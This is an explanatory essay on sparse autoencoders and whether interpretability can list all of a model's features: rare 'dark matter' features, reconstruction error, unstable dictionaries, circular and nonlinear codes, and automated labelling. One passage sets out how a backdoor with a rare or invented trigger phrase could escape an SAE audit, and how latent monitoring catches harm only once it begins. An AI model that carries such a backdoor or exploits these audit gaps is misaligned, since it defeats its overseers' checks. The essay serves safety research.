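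Olah suggests that these unseen features may be the "dark matter" of neural networks. He compares finding features to looking through a telescope, which shows the brightest stars first and fainter ones as it improves, while much of the universe may stay out of view. There could be other large groups of rare features, such as features for private individuals or for single passages that the model has memorized. He thinks rare features might be the vast majority, and that those below some frequency may be effectively impossible to find without a breakthrough.

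The weakest step in the estimate is the assumption that each coffee shop has its own feature. Claude might instead represent a shop by combining features for its neighbourhood, its type of business and part of its name, all of which it needs for other purposes. The number of missing features would then depend on what counts as a feature, and therefore on whether a single correct list exists. Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and the San Francisco estimate should be read that way.

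In the same collection, Olah wrote that progress on superposition had left five hurdles on the way to a mechanistic understanding of networks. Templeton and colleagues had described five obstacles of this kind two months earlier, beginning with the missing features themselves. The other four were:

- *Cross-layer superposition.* A model may spread a feature over several layers, and a dictionary for the middle layer cannot properly capture one that later layers partly represent.
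- *Attention superposition.* Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, may also have features packed together across them.
- *Interference weights.* When feature directions overlap, the weights appear to connect features that have nothing to do with each other, and it is hard to tell these connections from the ones that matter.
- *Scale.* Even with all the features and circuits separated, there would be too many for people to study one by one.

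Cross-layer and attention superposition are also coverage problems, and a larger dictionary at one layer would not solve them. Interference weights matter later, when auditors use features to infer behaviour. In a follow-up on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, the researchers suggested that whether one can ignore interference weights may be the pivotal question for any mechanistic analysis of a whole model.

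### What the dictionary fails to rebuild

Searching for particular concepts, such as boroughs or coffee shops, reveals only the gaps that someone thought to check. Reconstruction error includes everything the dictionary fails to capture, whether or not anyone can name it. Templeton and colleagues report that their reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, which leaves up to 35 per cent unexplained.

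The error limits what an auditor can conclude from the dictionary. Write $e$ for the error $x-\hat{x}$, and suppose that a later part of the model reads the activation along a direction $w$. Then

$$w\cdot x = w\cdot\hat{x}+w\cdot e,\qquad |w\cdot e|\le\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert .$$

The auditor can calculate only the first term from the latents. The second can be large even when the dictionary explains most of the variance, because variance is measured in squared lengths. If the dictionary explains 80 per cent of the variance, the error is typically about 45 per cent as long as the activation (measured from the average activation), since $\sqrt{0.2}\approx0.45$. For an activation of length 10 and a direction $w$ of length 1, the error could change the reading by up to about 4.5. If the reading calculated from the latents is −3, the true reading could be as high as about 1.5. The error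 will rarely point exactly along $w$, but an auditor making a claim about every input has to allow for the case where it does.

Researchers also measure how much the error harms the model's performance. They replace the activations at one layer with the reconstructions and see how much worse the model predicts the next token. The result can look excellent or poor depending on the scale. A common scale gives 0 per cent for setting the activations to zero and 100 per cent for leaving them alone, and the GPT-4 dictionary scores 98.2 per cent on it. Gao and colleagues considered this misleading, because setting the activations to zero damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. They preferred to estimate how much computation it would take to train a model that predicts as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstructions, which was 10 per cent of what GPT-4 took.

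Interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq puts the usual loss higher in a series of forum comments, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*. He estimates that inserting a state-of-the-art SAE typically reduces a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computation. His estimate is for one SAE at one layer. Studying circuits requires inserting several at once, which may increase the loss.

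This doesn't mean that the GPT-4 dictionary contains 10 per cent of GPT-4's features. The last nine-tenths of a training run improve average predictions only a little, so making predictions slightly worse is equivalent to removing much of the training computation. But the dictionary does not account for the difference between GPT-4 and a model trained with a tenth of the computation, and that difference matters a great deal to GPT-4's developers and users.

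Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 results in which one part of the error shrinks as the dictionary grows and another part does not. With 128 active latents per token, the formula gives an error of about 23 per cent of the variance for 16 million latents, about 20 per cent for a billion, and never less than about 18 per cent for a dictionary of any size. These figures extend the formula well beyond the sizes that the team tested. One possible explanation for the floor is that activations contain unstructured noise, in which case part of the error doesn't come from missing features.

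Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined what the error contains. (They use "dark matter" for the whole error, while Olah uses it for rare features.) They tested whether a linear formula could predict the error from the activation, using publicly available SAEs for two of Google's Gemma 2 models and one of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. On activations not used for fitting, the formula predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. This suggests that the SAEs mostly fail to learn whole regions of the activation space. Larger SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

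The rest of the error, which the formula could not predict, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active latents stayed the same, while the predictable part shrank. Engels and colleagues infer that most of the additional features a larger SAE would learn are in the predictable part. To check this, they trained a new SAE on each part of one dictionary's error. The one trained on the unpredictable part left more variance unexplained (59 per cent against 54), and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. The differences are modest, so the unpredictable part may still contain some ordinary features.

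Both parts of the error affect the model's output. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. A better method of choosing which latents to activate reduced the total error by 3 to 5 per cent but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged. So current dictionaries miss some information that affects the model's output, and larger dictionaries of the same kind may never capture it. Engels and colleagues concluded that researchers should look for ways to improve SAEs besides making them larger.

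Reconstruction error can make coverage look better than it is, because researchers report the error as an average. A dictionary could score very well while lacking most of a model's features, if the missing ones were rare enough.

### Coverage in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since released dictionaries for many more models and layers. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 (2025) is a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models. He, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba trained SAEs for three Qwen3 models (*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). They covered three places in each layer of the two smaller models. Covering more of a model helps find features that a dictionary for a single middle layer would miss.

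Individual dictionaries, however, are often much smaller than those of 2024. The ones for the smallest Qwen3 model have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each, so a total in the millions comes from adding up many dictionaries, and it can count a concept several times if the model carries that concept through several layers. If the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet holds for Qwen3, a dictionary with 65,000 live latents would resolve concepts that occur about once in 65,000 tokens. But for the outputs of attention layers, He and colleagues found that dictionaries of 65,000 latents preserved the model's performance less reliably than those of 16,000. They suggest that the larger ones may have split stable features into less consistent pieces.

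There is also recent evidence that dictionaries can miss something quite common. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) studied how language models translate, mainly in a small Gemma 3 model. They chose sentences that the model translated well in one pair of languages and badly in another, and copied the activation at the last token of the prompt from the good case into the bad one, one layer at a time. When the good translation was into English and they copied the activation at around layer 16 of 34, the output usually switched to English. Copying an activation from an unrelated sentence had the same effect, as did adding a single direction, the average difference between the good cases and the bad ones.

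No set of latents from Gemma Scope 2 could reproduce this switch. Qian and Scherrer found the direction by comparing cases they had chosen in advance, and an auditor who had only the dictionary would probably have missed it. They intervened at only one token position, so the result may not apply to the model's choice of language in general. But output language is an obvious property of a translation, and the gap is not due to rarity. Qian and Scherrer note that changing the latents cannot affect the reconstruction error, so reconstruction quality limits what an analysis of the latents can establish.

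Beyond a certain amount, more training data does little to improve an SAE's reconstructions. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of four designs on three language models, using between 5 million and 500 million tokens. The reconstructions preserved the model's predictions nearly as well with 25 or 50 million tokens as with 500 million.

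The latents themselves took much longer to settle. Ghosh and colleagues matched the latents of each smaller run one to one with those of the 500-million-token run. In one set of SAEs for a Gemma 2 model, 2 per cent had a close match after 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent after 50 million. An SAE can therefore come close to its best reconstruction of activations while most of its latents are still changing. The unmatched latents could be incomplete versions of the later ones, or they could divide the same activations in a different but equally good way. In either case, a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that a list of latents is complete.

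Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples of training data with samples chosen to be as varied as possible. The varied samples gave worse reconstructions, but in 79 per cent of comparisons they gave latents that were easier to describe. Varied sampling might also help an SAE learn rare features, because it gives more weight to unusual activations. For a safety audit, that could justify somewhat worse reconstruction on average.

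### Whether the missing features matter

One could argue that a safety audit doesn't need to find rare features. Olah says that their rarity makes them less important. Templeton and colleagues speculate that features follow Zipf's law, a pattern in which the second most common item appears half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. If a model had 1.2 billion features that followed this pattern, the most common 1 per cent (12 million) would account for nearly 80 per cent of all feature activations.

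The features most relevant to safety may well be among the common ones. Text from the internet is full of lies, flattery and betrayal, so a model is likely to learn features for them, and these features should be active often in the similar text used to train an SAE. Latents can also generalize beyond the examples in the SAE's training data. Templeton and colleagues found a latent for security vulnerabilities that fires both on discussions of them and on vulnerable code. They hoped that an SAE trained on text about a danger would also detect instances of it, though they called the evidence very preliminary.

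This is a good argument for using dictionaries to look for dangerous behaviour. It is a much weaker argument for the claim that a model will never do something, because the SAE's loss depends on how common and how strong a feature is, not on how much harm it could do. Suppose an attacker trains a model to write vulnerable code whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. The model then needs a feature, or some combination of features, that responds to the phrase and activates the features for writing vulnerable code. The dictionary probably contains the features for writing vulnerable code. But if the phrase comes up once in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text, the SAE would encounter it about 4 times in a training run as long as the GPT-4 SAE's. By the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, the dictionary would need about 10 billion live latents to have an even chance of including a feature for the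 phrase.

An attacker can make the problem worse by inventing a phrase that appears in no public text. The model can still learn the phrase from a few hundred examples in its training data, but an SAE trained on ordinary text would have no examples to learn from. Developers could reduce this risk by training the SAE on everything the model was trained on, including data from the later stages in which it learns to act as an assistant. Templeton and colleagues did not do this for Claude 3 Sonnet, and their SAEs' training data included no text formatted as a conversation with a user. Even training on all of the model's data would not be enough if the phrase appeared too rarely for the SAE to learn it.

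The trigger could also be a rare combination of common features, such as a particular date and a particular programming language. A dictionary might then contain every feature involved and still not reveal the trigger.

A developer who has found only the features for writing vulnerable code can still monitor those latents while the model is in use and stop a response when they fire unexpectedly, even without knowing what triggered them. This could prevent harm if the latents fire reliably and the model has no other way to write vulnerable code. But monitoring catches the behaviour only once it has begun, and it gives no assurance beforehand that no trigger exists.

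## Whether a model has one correct list of features

Anyone who says that a dictionary lacks most of a model's features assumes that the model has a definite set of them. This assumption is the second premise of enumerative safety.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) defines a canonical set of units as one that is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its members divides into smaller ones). There is now good evidence that SAEs do not find a canonical set. It is harder to tell whether this is because no such set exists or because SAEs are the wrong tool for finding it.

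### What a complete catalogue assumes

Lewis Smith, who named the strong feature hypothesis in an essay, divides it into two assumptions. The first, the strong linear representation hypothesis, is that a network represents all its features as directions. The second, which he calls the monosemanticity assumption, is that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. Together they imply that a large enough catalogue of features completely describes the model.

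Neither assumption is enough alone. If only the weak linear representation hypothesis is true, a catalogue could contain every meaningful direction and still omit whatever the model represents in another way. If the strong form is true but some directions have no single meaning, the catalogue could contain everything, but auditors could not label some of the entries. Smith's example is a variable that counts how many times an internal procedure has run. It has a simple role in the computation but corresponds to nothing in the input or output.

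Smith thinks the weak form is well supported. But finding many clean directions does not show that everything in the network is a clean direction. An auditor who only wants to find an example of a dangerous feature can manage with the weak form, while a guarantee that there are none requires both strong assumptions. (Smith also argues that a direction's meaning depends on how the network uses it, and that a network can compute things it never explicitly represents, but those objections bear on later premises.)

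He also doubts that concepts have a natural smallest size. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and a network could represent greyhounds with their own direction or as a variation on "dog". Training a larger dictionary won't show which division is correct. Gao and colleagues pointed out that, in the limit, an SAE could learn one latent for every activation in its training data. It would then reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active latent, and its dictionary would just be a copy of the data.

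### Nine latents for six features

Smith has a small example of how a larger dictionary can be a worse description. Suppose a model has three colour features (red, green and blue) and three shape features (circle, square and triangle), with directions of length 1 at right angles to one another. Every input shows one coloured shape, so the activation for a blue square is

$$x=d_{\text{blue}}+d_{\text{square}}.$$

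A dictionary with six latents, one for each feature, reconstructs this activation perfectly with two latents at strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. A larger dictionary can have a latent for each of the nine combinations. Its latent for blue squares points along the sum of the blue and square directions. That sum has length $\sqrt2$, so this latent alone reconstructs the activation perfectly at strength $\sqrt2$, and the penalty is only about $1.41\lambda$. An SAE that limits the number of active latents also does better with the nine combinations, because it needs one latent per input instead of two.

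Training therefore favours nine latents, although the model uses six features. In the earlier example of three arrows in the plane, the penalty favoured the correct dictionary because each feature could occur by itself, but here a colour never occurs without a shape. The discrepancy grows quickly as the objects get more complicated. Ten attributes with three values each make 30 features but 59,049 combinations.

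Each of the nine latents describes something in the input, but none represents blue alone, so an auditor who wants to know how the model responds to blue has to notice that three of them share a component. The larger dictionary also fails on new combinations. If the SAE's training data contained no green triangles, the dictionary would have only eight latents. No mixture of these eight can exactly reconstruct a green triangle, because every latent that contains green also adds a circle or a square, and latents cannot fire at negative strength. The dictionary of six can represent a green triangle even if none appeared in the training data. An auditor needs a dictionary that can do this to make claims about all possible inputs.

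### Splitting and absorption

Researchers noticed early on that latents change as dictionaries grow. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary, they found three latents instead, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. They called this *feature splitting*. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives another example, from an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B, where one latent fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L".

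This kind of splitting does little harm, because both latents are easy to find and together they cover the concept. The same is true of the two narrower features that the shop's auditor used in place of "out of stock". Chanin and colleagues could detect such splitting by training a linear probe on the one latent that best identified a first letter, then on the best two, and checking whether the second latent made the probe clearly more accurate.

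*Absorption* is more serious. In another SAE for the same model, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S". It fired on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", although the model can spell the word. A latent for "short" and its variants fired instead. This latent's direction has a component along the "starts with S" direction. The component is about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction.

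To check that this component mattered, the team asked the model for the first letter of "short" and switched off one latent at a time. Switching off the latent for "short" had by far the largest effect on the answer. After they removed the "starts with S" component from that latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. So the model was using the first-letter information in the "short" latent, and an auditor looking only at the "starts with S" latent would have concluded that this information was absent.

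The cause is the same arithmetic as for coloured shapes. "Short" always starts with S, so one merged latent can represent both the word and its first letter at a lower penalty than two separate latents. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features, one active on 25 per cent of inputs and the others on 5 per cent. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. The team then made the second feature active only when the first was. The first latent stopped firing whenever the second feature was present, so it missed a fifth of the inputs where the first feature was active. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting.

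They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. Ghosh and colleagues report that more training data does not reliably reduce it.

Because of absorption, an auditor can find that a latent's examples fit its label and still miss exceptions that the label doesn't predict. A latent that appears to track deception might not activate on one common kind of deception because a narrower latent has absorbed it. The information is still in the dictionary, but in the narrower latent.

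### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes by moving latents between them. They trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model. They measured the similarity of two latents by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. They classed a latent in the larger dictionary as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller one was below 0.7.

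Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 were novel relative to the smaller dictionary, which had 768 latents. One novel latent fires on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. Adding novel latents to the smaller dictionary improved its reconstructions on average, so they supplied information that it lacked. The remaining latents in the larger dictionary could replace similar ones in the smaller. Some of these resembled several of the smaller dictionary's latents, as a latent for blue squares resembles both a latent for blue and a latent for squares.

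This suggested that latents in large dictionaries might be compounds of simpler features. To take them apart, the team trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first SAE's latents instead of the model's activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E.

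The team tested the decompositions by giving another model, GPT-4o-mini, the descriptions of the parts and asking it to pick the original latent out of five. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

These results show that many latents share parts, but the model may still treat "Einstein" as a unit. A network could have an Einstein feature with a direction close to those for scientists and Germans, so that later layers treat him as both without extra computation. The meta-SAE also explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions it was trained on, and the remainder may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German physicists. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and conclude only that training larger SAEs is unlikely to find them.

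### How many latents should fire

Anyone training an SAE has to decide how many latents should fire on an average token. Researchers usually treat this as a trade-off between interpretability, which is better with fewer active latents, and reconstruction, which is better with more. *Sparse but Wrong* argues that there is a correct number, and that an SAE with any other number learns incorrect features.

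One experiment used artificial activations made from 50 known features, some of which tended to occur together, with 11 active on average. An SAE with 11 active latents recovered the features exactly. An SAE with 18 learned many of them but mixed others together. An SAE with 5 mixed features throughout its dictionary, which gave it a lower reconstruction error (2.73) than the correct dictionary had when limited to 5 active latents (4.88).

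When 5 latents have to account for 11 features, each latent can reduce the error by including a little of the features that usually accompany its own and subtracting a little of those that rarely do. A latent for French poetry might therefore include a small negative amount of the Harry Potter feature. The paper proves that when too few latents are active, training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

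For Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, concepts were easiest to detect from a few latents when about 200 latents were active at once. Many public SAEs use fewer than 100. The paper also estimates the correct number of active latents from how much the latents' directions overlap, but for one Gemma layer this measure barely changed over a wide range of values, so it is mainly useful for ruling out values that are clearly too low. In another Gemma layer, some latents seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed at 750 active latents, so there may be no single setting that suits every latent.

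This result partly supports the second premise. In the artificial example there is one correct list, and an SAE with the right setting finds it. Some disagreement between dictionaries could therefore come from bad settings, even if the model has a definite set of features. But anyone using the usual test, which is to choose the dictionary with the lower error at a given sparsity, would have rejected the correct one.

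### A different dictionary for each seed

An SAE starts training from random numbers generated from a *seed*. If there is one correct list and SAEs find it, changing only the seed should hardly affect the result. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with different seeds on identical data in an identical order. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one so that the matched directions were as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same paired latent.

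Two SAEs trained with different random seeds on Pythia 160M, a small research model, shared only 42 per cent of their roughly 32,000 latents. For Llama 3 8B and SAEs with 131,000 latents, the figure was 30 per cent. Longer training increased the overlap, but adding latents reduced it. When nine SAEs were trained on Pythia with different seeds, on average about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight.

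The unmatched latents were harder to describe on average, but many had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The most similar latent in the other SAE had a vague description about characters inside longer words, and that description predicted its activations poorly. A single training run therefore probably misses many latents that people could understand.

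Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared SAEs trained with 96 different random seeds. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and was trained on activations from one layer of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5 per cent. About 52 per cent of latents were stable and 10 per cent were unstable. With ten times as much training data (10 billion tokens), the unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent.

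These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because a latent needs only one similar direction in another run, while theirs had to match in both the encoder and the decoder. The teams also studied different parts of different models. The design of the SAE matters too, as Gerasimov and colleagues found when they compared several on the same GPT-2 layer:

| SAE design | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
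|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

Several runs can make the same mistake, so agreement between them doesn't show that their features are correct. Runs of the ReLU design agree with each other most often but leave the most variance unexplained. Runs of TopK dictionaries agree more when fewer latents are active, but *Sparse but Wrong* found that too few active latents produce incorrect features.

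Unstable latents mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns such as fragments of words. They also matter less to the model's predictions. Removing stable latents from the reconstruction worsened predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided most of the instability by pooling latents from several runs, keeping those that recurred most often, and briefly training the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one.

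The unstable latents are not just noise, because together those from one run cover much the same region of the activation space as those from another. The team explains this with an artificial example of 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had directions spread over the whole space, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. They also recovered the plane, but their latents pointed in different directions within it, so a latent for one of those 20 features had only about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing in another run. With so many features in two dimensions, many sets of directions describe the data about equally well.

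This mechanism can produce the kind of instability found in GPT-2, but the team does not claim that it explains every unstable latent. More data may not remove the ambiguity. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on part of a dataset and on all of it will eventually learn the same latents, but their proof assumes that all the best dictionaries contain the same directions, which is a version of the claim in dispute.

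### Days of the week on a circle

A plane can also be the natural unit. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, a model from the French company Mistral, represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. If Monday is day 0, the position of day $j$ is roughly

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi j}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi j}{7}\right).$$

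On a circle of the seven days of the week, moving forward one day is a rotation of about 51 degrees. Moving two days forward from Saturday is a rotation of about 103 degrees, which passes Sunday and reaches Monday without a special rule for the end of the week. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circular representations of the days in this kind of calculation.

It's unclear how many features the circle adds to a list. An auditor could count two, one for each coordinate, but neither coordinate means anything by itself, and rotating the axes gives another pair that is just as good. Seven features, one for each day, would be easier to label but would leave out the order of the days. The paper's finding of a continuous notion of time suggests that the model also represents times between days. If so, no finite number of points covers the circle. The circle is a counterexample to the linear representation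 hypothesis as Elhage and colleagues first stated it, in which each feature has one direction.

In Anthropic's July 2024 notes, Olah replies that this statement combined the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they are linear in the mathematical sense. Linearity requires the model to represent several features together by adding their vectors, and a stronger feature by a longer vector. Olah thinks linearity is a much deeper property than one-dimensionality. A circular feature can be linear if the angle represents the day, the distance from the centre represents the strength, and the plane of the circle is nearly at right angles to the model's other features.

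Each point on the circle then defines a direction with a fixed meaning, and a probe or a steering vector for "Tuesday" still works. But there are infinitely many such directions, and none is more fundamental than the rest. Olah suggests treating them as a single multidimensional feature if the model's representation is continuous, for example if "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. He expects most interpretability research could adapt to multidimensional features with little change. If representations turned out not to add, researchers would have to reconsider basic questions such as how to interpret weights.

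This is a good answer for auditing, at least for circles. Suppose a later part of the model reads the activation along a direction $w$, and let $w_P$ be the part of $w$ that lies in the plane of the circle. If the activation's strength in that plane is at most $r$, the circle can add no more than

$$r\,\lVert w_P\rVert$$

to the reading, whatever the day or time. One calculation covers infinitely many points. The list of features would then include planes and more complicated shapes as well as directions, and it could still be finite. But researchers would have to identify each shape correctly, and a standard SAE returns only individual directions.

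### Codes that do not add up

Some codes would not satisfy even Olah's broader definition. For example, a network could store two digits in a single number by multiplying the first by 10 and adding the second, so that 3 and 7 become 37. Both digits lie along the same direction, and only their scale distinguishes them. Doubling the activation produces 74, which stands for the digits 7 and 4 rather than stronger versions of the original features.

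In 2024 Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time, to repeat a sequence. The networks stored the token at each position at a different scale, instead of giving each position its own directions. A dictionary of directions, however large, would describe such a network badly. Language models have a different design, and the finding does not show that they store information the same way.

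A network could also use *combinatorial* codes, in which a concept corresponds to a set of active directions and no direction means anything alone. Choosing 3 directions out of 10 gives 120 possible sets. A neuron in the next layer can recognize one of these sets by adding the readings along its three directions and firing only if the total is greater than 2, so later layers could easily use the code. An SAE might return the 10 directions, which nobody could label, or the 120 combinations, which people could label but the network does not store separately.

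Garg and colleagues proved that a network needs fewer neurons to store its features if it decodes them nonlinearly, which is a reason to take nonlinear codes seriously. But training may favour features with their own directions, because later neurons can read them in a single step. The part of the reconstruction error that Engels and colleagues could not predict from the activation may contain nonlinear codes, or it may be mostly noise. The evidence for nonlinear codes in large language models is still indirect, but anyone making a claim about all of a model's features has to rule them out.

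### What is left of "all"

Many researchers who use SAEs don't think they need a canonical list. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, and Leask and colleagues suggest trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever works best for the task. This advice is sensible for detecting a particular concept or generating hypotheses about a model.

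Enumerative safety doesn't strictly need a unique list, since an auditor could use either of two complete lists. "All" could then mean every entry in one adequate description, even if another auditor preferred a different one. But the dictionaries in these experiments capture different information as well as dividing it differently, and each is incomplete. Adding latents from a larger dictionary improved a smaller one, and runs with different seeds missed latents with clear meanings. An auditor who gives up uniqueness therefore still has to find the missing part or establish a limit on what it can do.

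A second answer is to audit subspaces, because they are more reproducible than individual latents. The limit for the circle also applies to a subspace with more dimensions, and it doesn't depend on which directions an SAE learns. "All" would then mean every activation in the subspace, including combinations of features that nobody has named.

This is useful only if the subspace is small. Gerasimov and colleagues estimate that the unstable latents in GPT-2 effectively span 59 to 65 per cent of the available dimensions. Projecting a typical direction $w$ onto such a subspace preserves about 77 to 81 per cent of its length, since $\sqrt{0.59}\approx0.77$ and $\sqrt{0.65}\approx0.81$. The resulting limit is barely tighter than one for an arbitrary activation of the same size. It also allows many activations the model never produces, so a safe model would probably fail the audit. Researchers would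 need to divide the region into much smaller pieces that recur across runs.

*Parameter decomposition* changes what goes on the list. Researchers including Sharkey and Bushnaq have proposed dividing up a model's weights, which are fixed, instead of its activations, which vary with the input. The aim is to write the weights as a sum of components,

$$W=P_1+P_2+\dots+P_C,$$

so that the model needs only a few components on any one input and each component is as simple as possible. A component is then a piece of the model's machinery, such as the part that looks up a particular fact, and a feature is something that this machinery reads or writes.

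The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, estimates how much each component contributes to the output for a given input. It then trains the components so that those with the largest contributions can reproduce the output by themselves. A later version, stochastic parameter decomposition, uses many very simple components and learns to predict which ones matter for each input. During training it randomly weakens those it predicts to be unimportant and penalizes any change in the output. Both methods recovered the known mechanisms of small artificial networks. The second was less sensitive to its settings and also worked on somewhat larger networks.

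This approach is useful for an audit because a model has a finite number of weights, and the auditor can check whether the components add up to them, so nothing has to be left over as unexplained error. But different sets of components can add up to the same weights. For example, if a layer copies two numbers $(a,b)$ unchanged, its weights are the sum of a component that copies $a$ and another that copies $b$. They are also the sum of a component that copies the part of the input along the diagonal $(1,1)$ and another that copies the part along $(1,-1)$.

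If most inputs have only one of the two numbers nonzero, the first decomposition needs one component for each of those inputs and the second needs two, so the method selects the first. The selection depends on the inputs used to find the components, as it does with an SAE's latents. If the two numbers were always equal in the training data, the second decomposition would need only its diagonal component, which would favor selecting it instead. "All" would have a definite meaning for the weights, because an auditor could account for every one, but the division into mechanisms could still change with the data.

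## What it takes to understand each feature

The third premise of enumerative safety is that people can work out what every feature on the list represents and does. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of latents, so researchers have language models label them.

### How a latent gets its label

A team at OpenAI introduced automated labelling for neurons in 2023, and researchers now use much the same procedure for SAEs:

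1. They run the model on a large collection of text and save passages on which the latent fires, highlighting the tokens where it does. Most of these are the strongest examples, though many versions add a sample of weaker ones.
2. They show the passages to a second language model, the labeller, and ask for a short description.
3. They give the description to another model, along with passages that the labeller did not see, and ask it to predict where the latent fires.

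The label's score is the agreement between these predictions and the measured activations. The OpenAI team had the predicting model estimate the latent's strength on every token, which takes a lot of compute. Two tests that need less compute are now common. In *detection*, the model predicts which passages the latent fires on. In *fuzzing*, researchers mark some tokens in each passage, and the model predicts whether the latent fires on the marked tokens.

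A high score shows that the label is informative enough to distinguish typical passages where the latent fires from typical passages where it doesn't. Many neurons fail this test. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus label 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, and found the latents significantly more interpretable on average.

But the test can be easy. If the passages where the latent doesn't fire come from random web pages, a latent that fires only on photosynthesis may pass with the label "biology". Anthropic described a harder test in August 2024. Claude wrote pairs of sentences that were as similar as possible, except that only one involved a given concept. When a latent fired on just one of the two, Claude had to predict which, using examples of the latent's activations. The researchers designed this test because they often found cases like a "flower" latent that fired on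 a description of one kind of flower but not another.

The scores are also coarse. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) notes that it is hard to show statistically significant differences between SAE designs with them, and suggests that the scores alone may not be enough to evaluate SAEs.

### What a silent latent tells an auditor

Suppose a latent is labeled "the user asks for help with a fraud", and an auditor has a million messages and knows which ones make that request.

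| | Request for help with a fraud | Any other message | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Latent is silent | 620 | 998,980 | 999,600 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The latent's specificity is 380/400, or 95 per cent. Its sensitivity is 380/1,000, or 38 per cent. (Machine learning papers often call these precision and recall, and in medicine "specificity" means something else.)

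Anyone who reads only the messages on which the latent fires will think the label is excellent. An automated score probably won't reveal the problem either. If the test includes 50 random messages on which the latent doesn't fire, there is only a 3 per cent chance that any of them is a request for help with a fraud.

High specificity is enough to show that the model can recognize fraud, but a claim that fraud is absent depends on sensitivity. Overall, one message in 1,000 is a fraud request. Among messages that leave the latent inactive, the rate is about one in 1,600, so its inactivity is hardly any reassurance. If the latent had a sensitivity of 99 per cent, the rate would be about one in 100,000. The same problem affects an audit of the weights, because a proof that this latent never contributes to a harmful reply would not cover the 620 requests that the model represents in some other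 way.

Anthropic measured sensitivity in July 2024, using the latents that Templeton and colleagues had presented as clear examples. For each concept, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets and rated the concept's relevance from 0 to 10. The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to give enough data. The other three latents, for neuroscience, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions, mostly did not fire on the relevant snippets, even though a latent counted as firing if it fired on even one token. The neuroscience latent did not fire on a passage about why axons do not grow through scars in the central nervous system, which Claude had rated 10, and the tourist attractions latent did not fire on an account of Angkor Wat.

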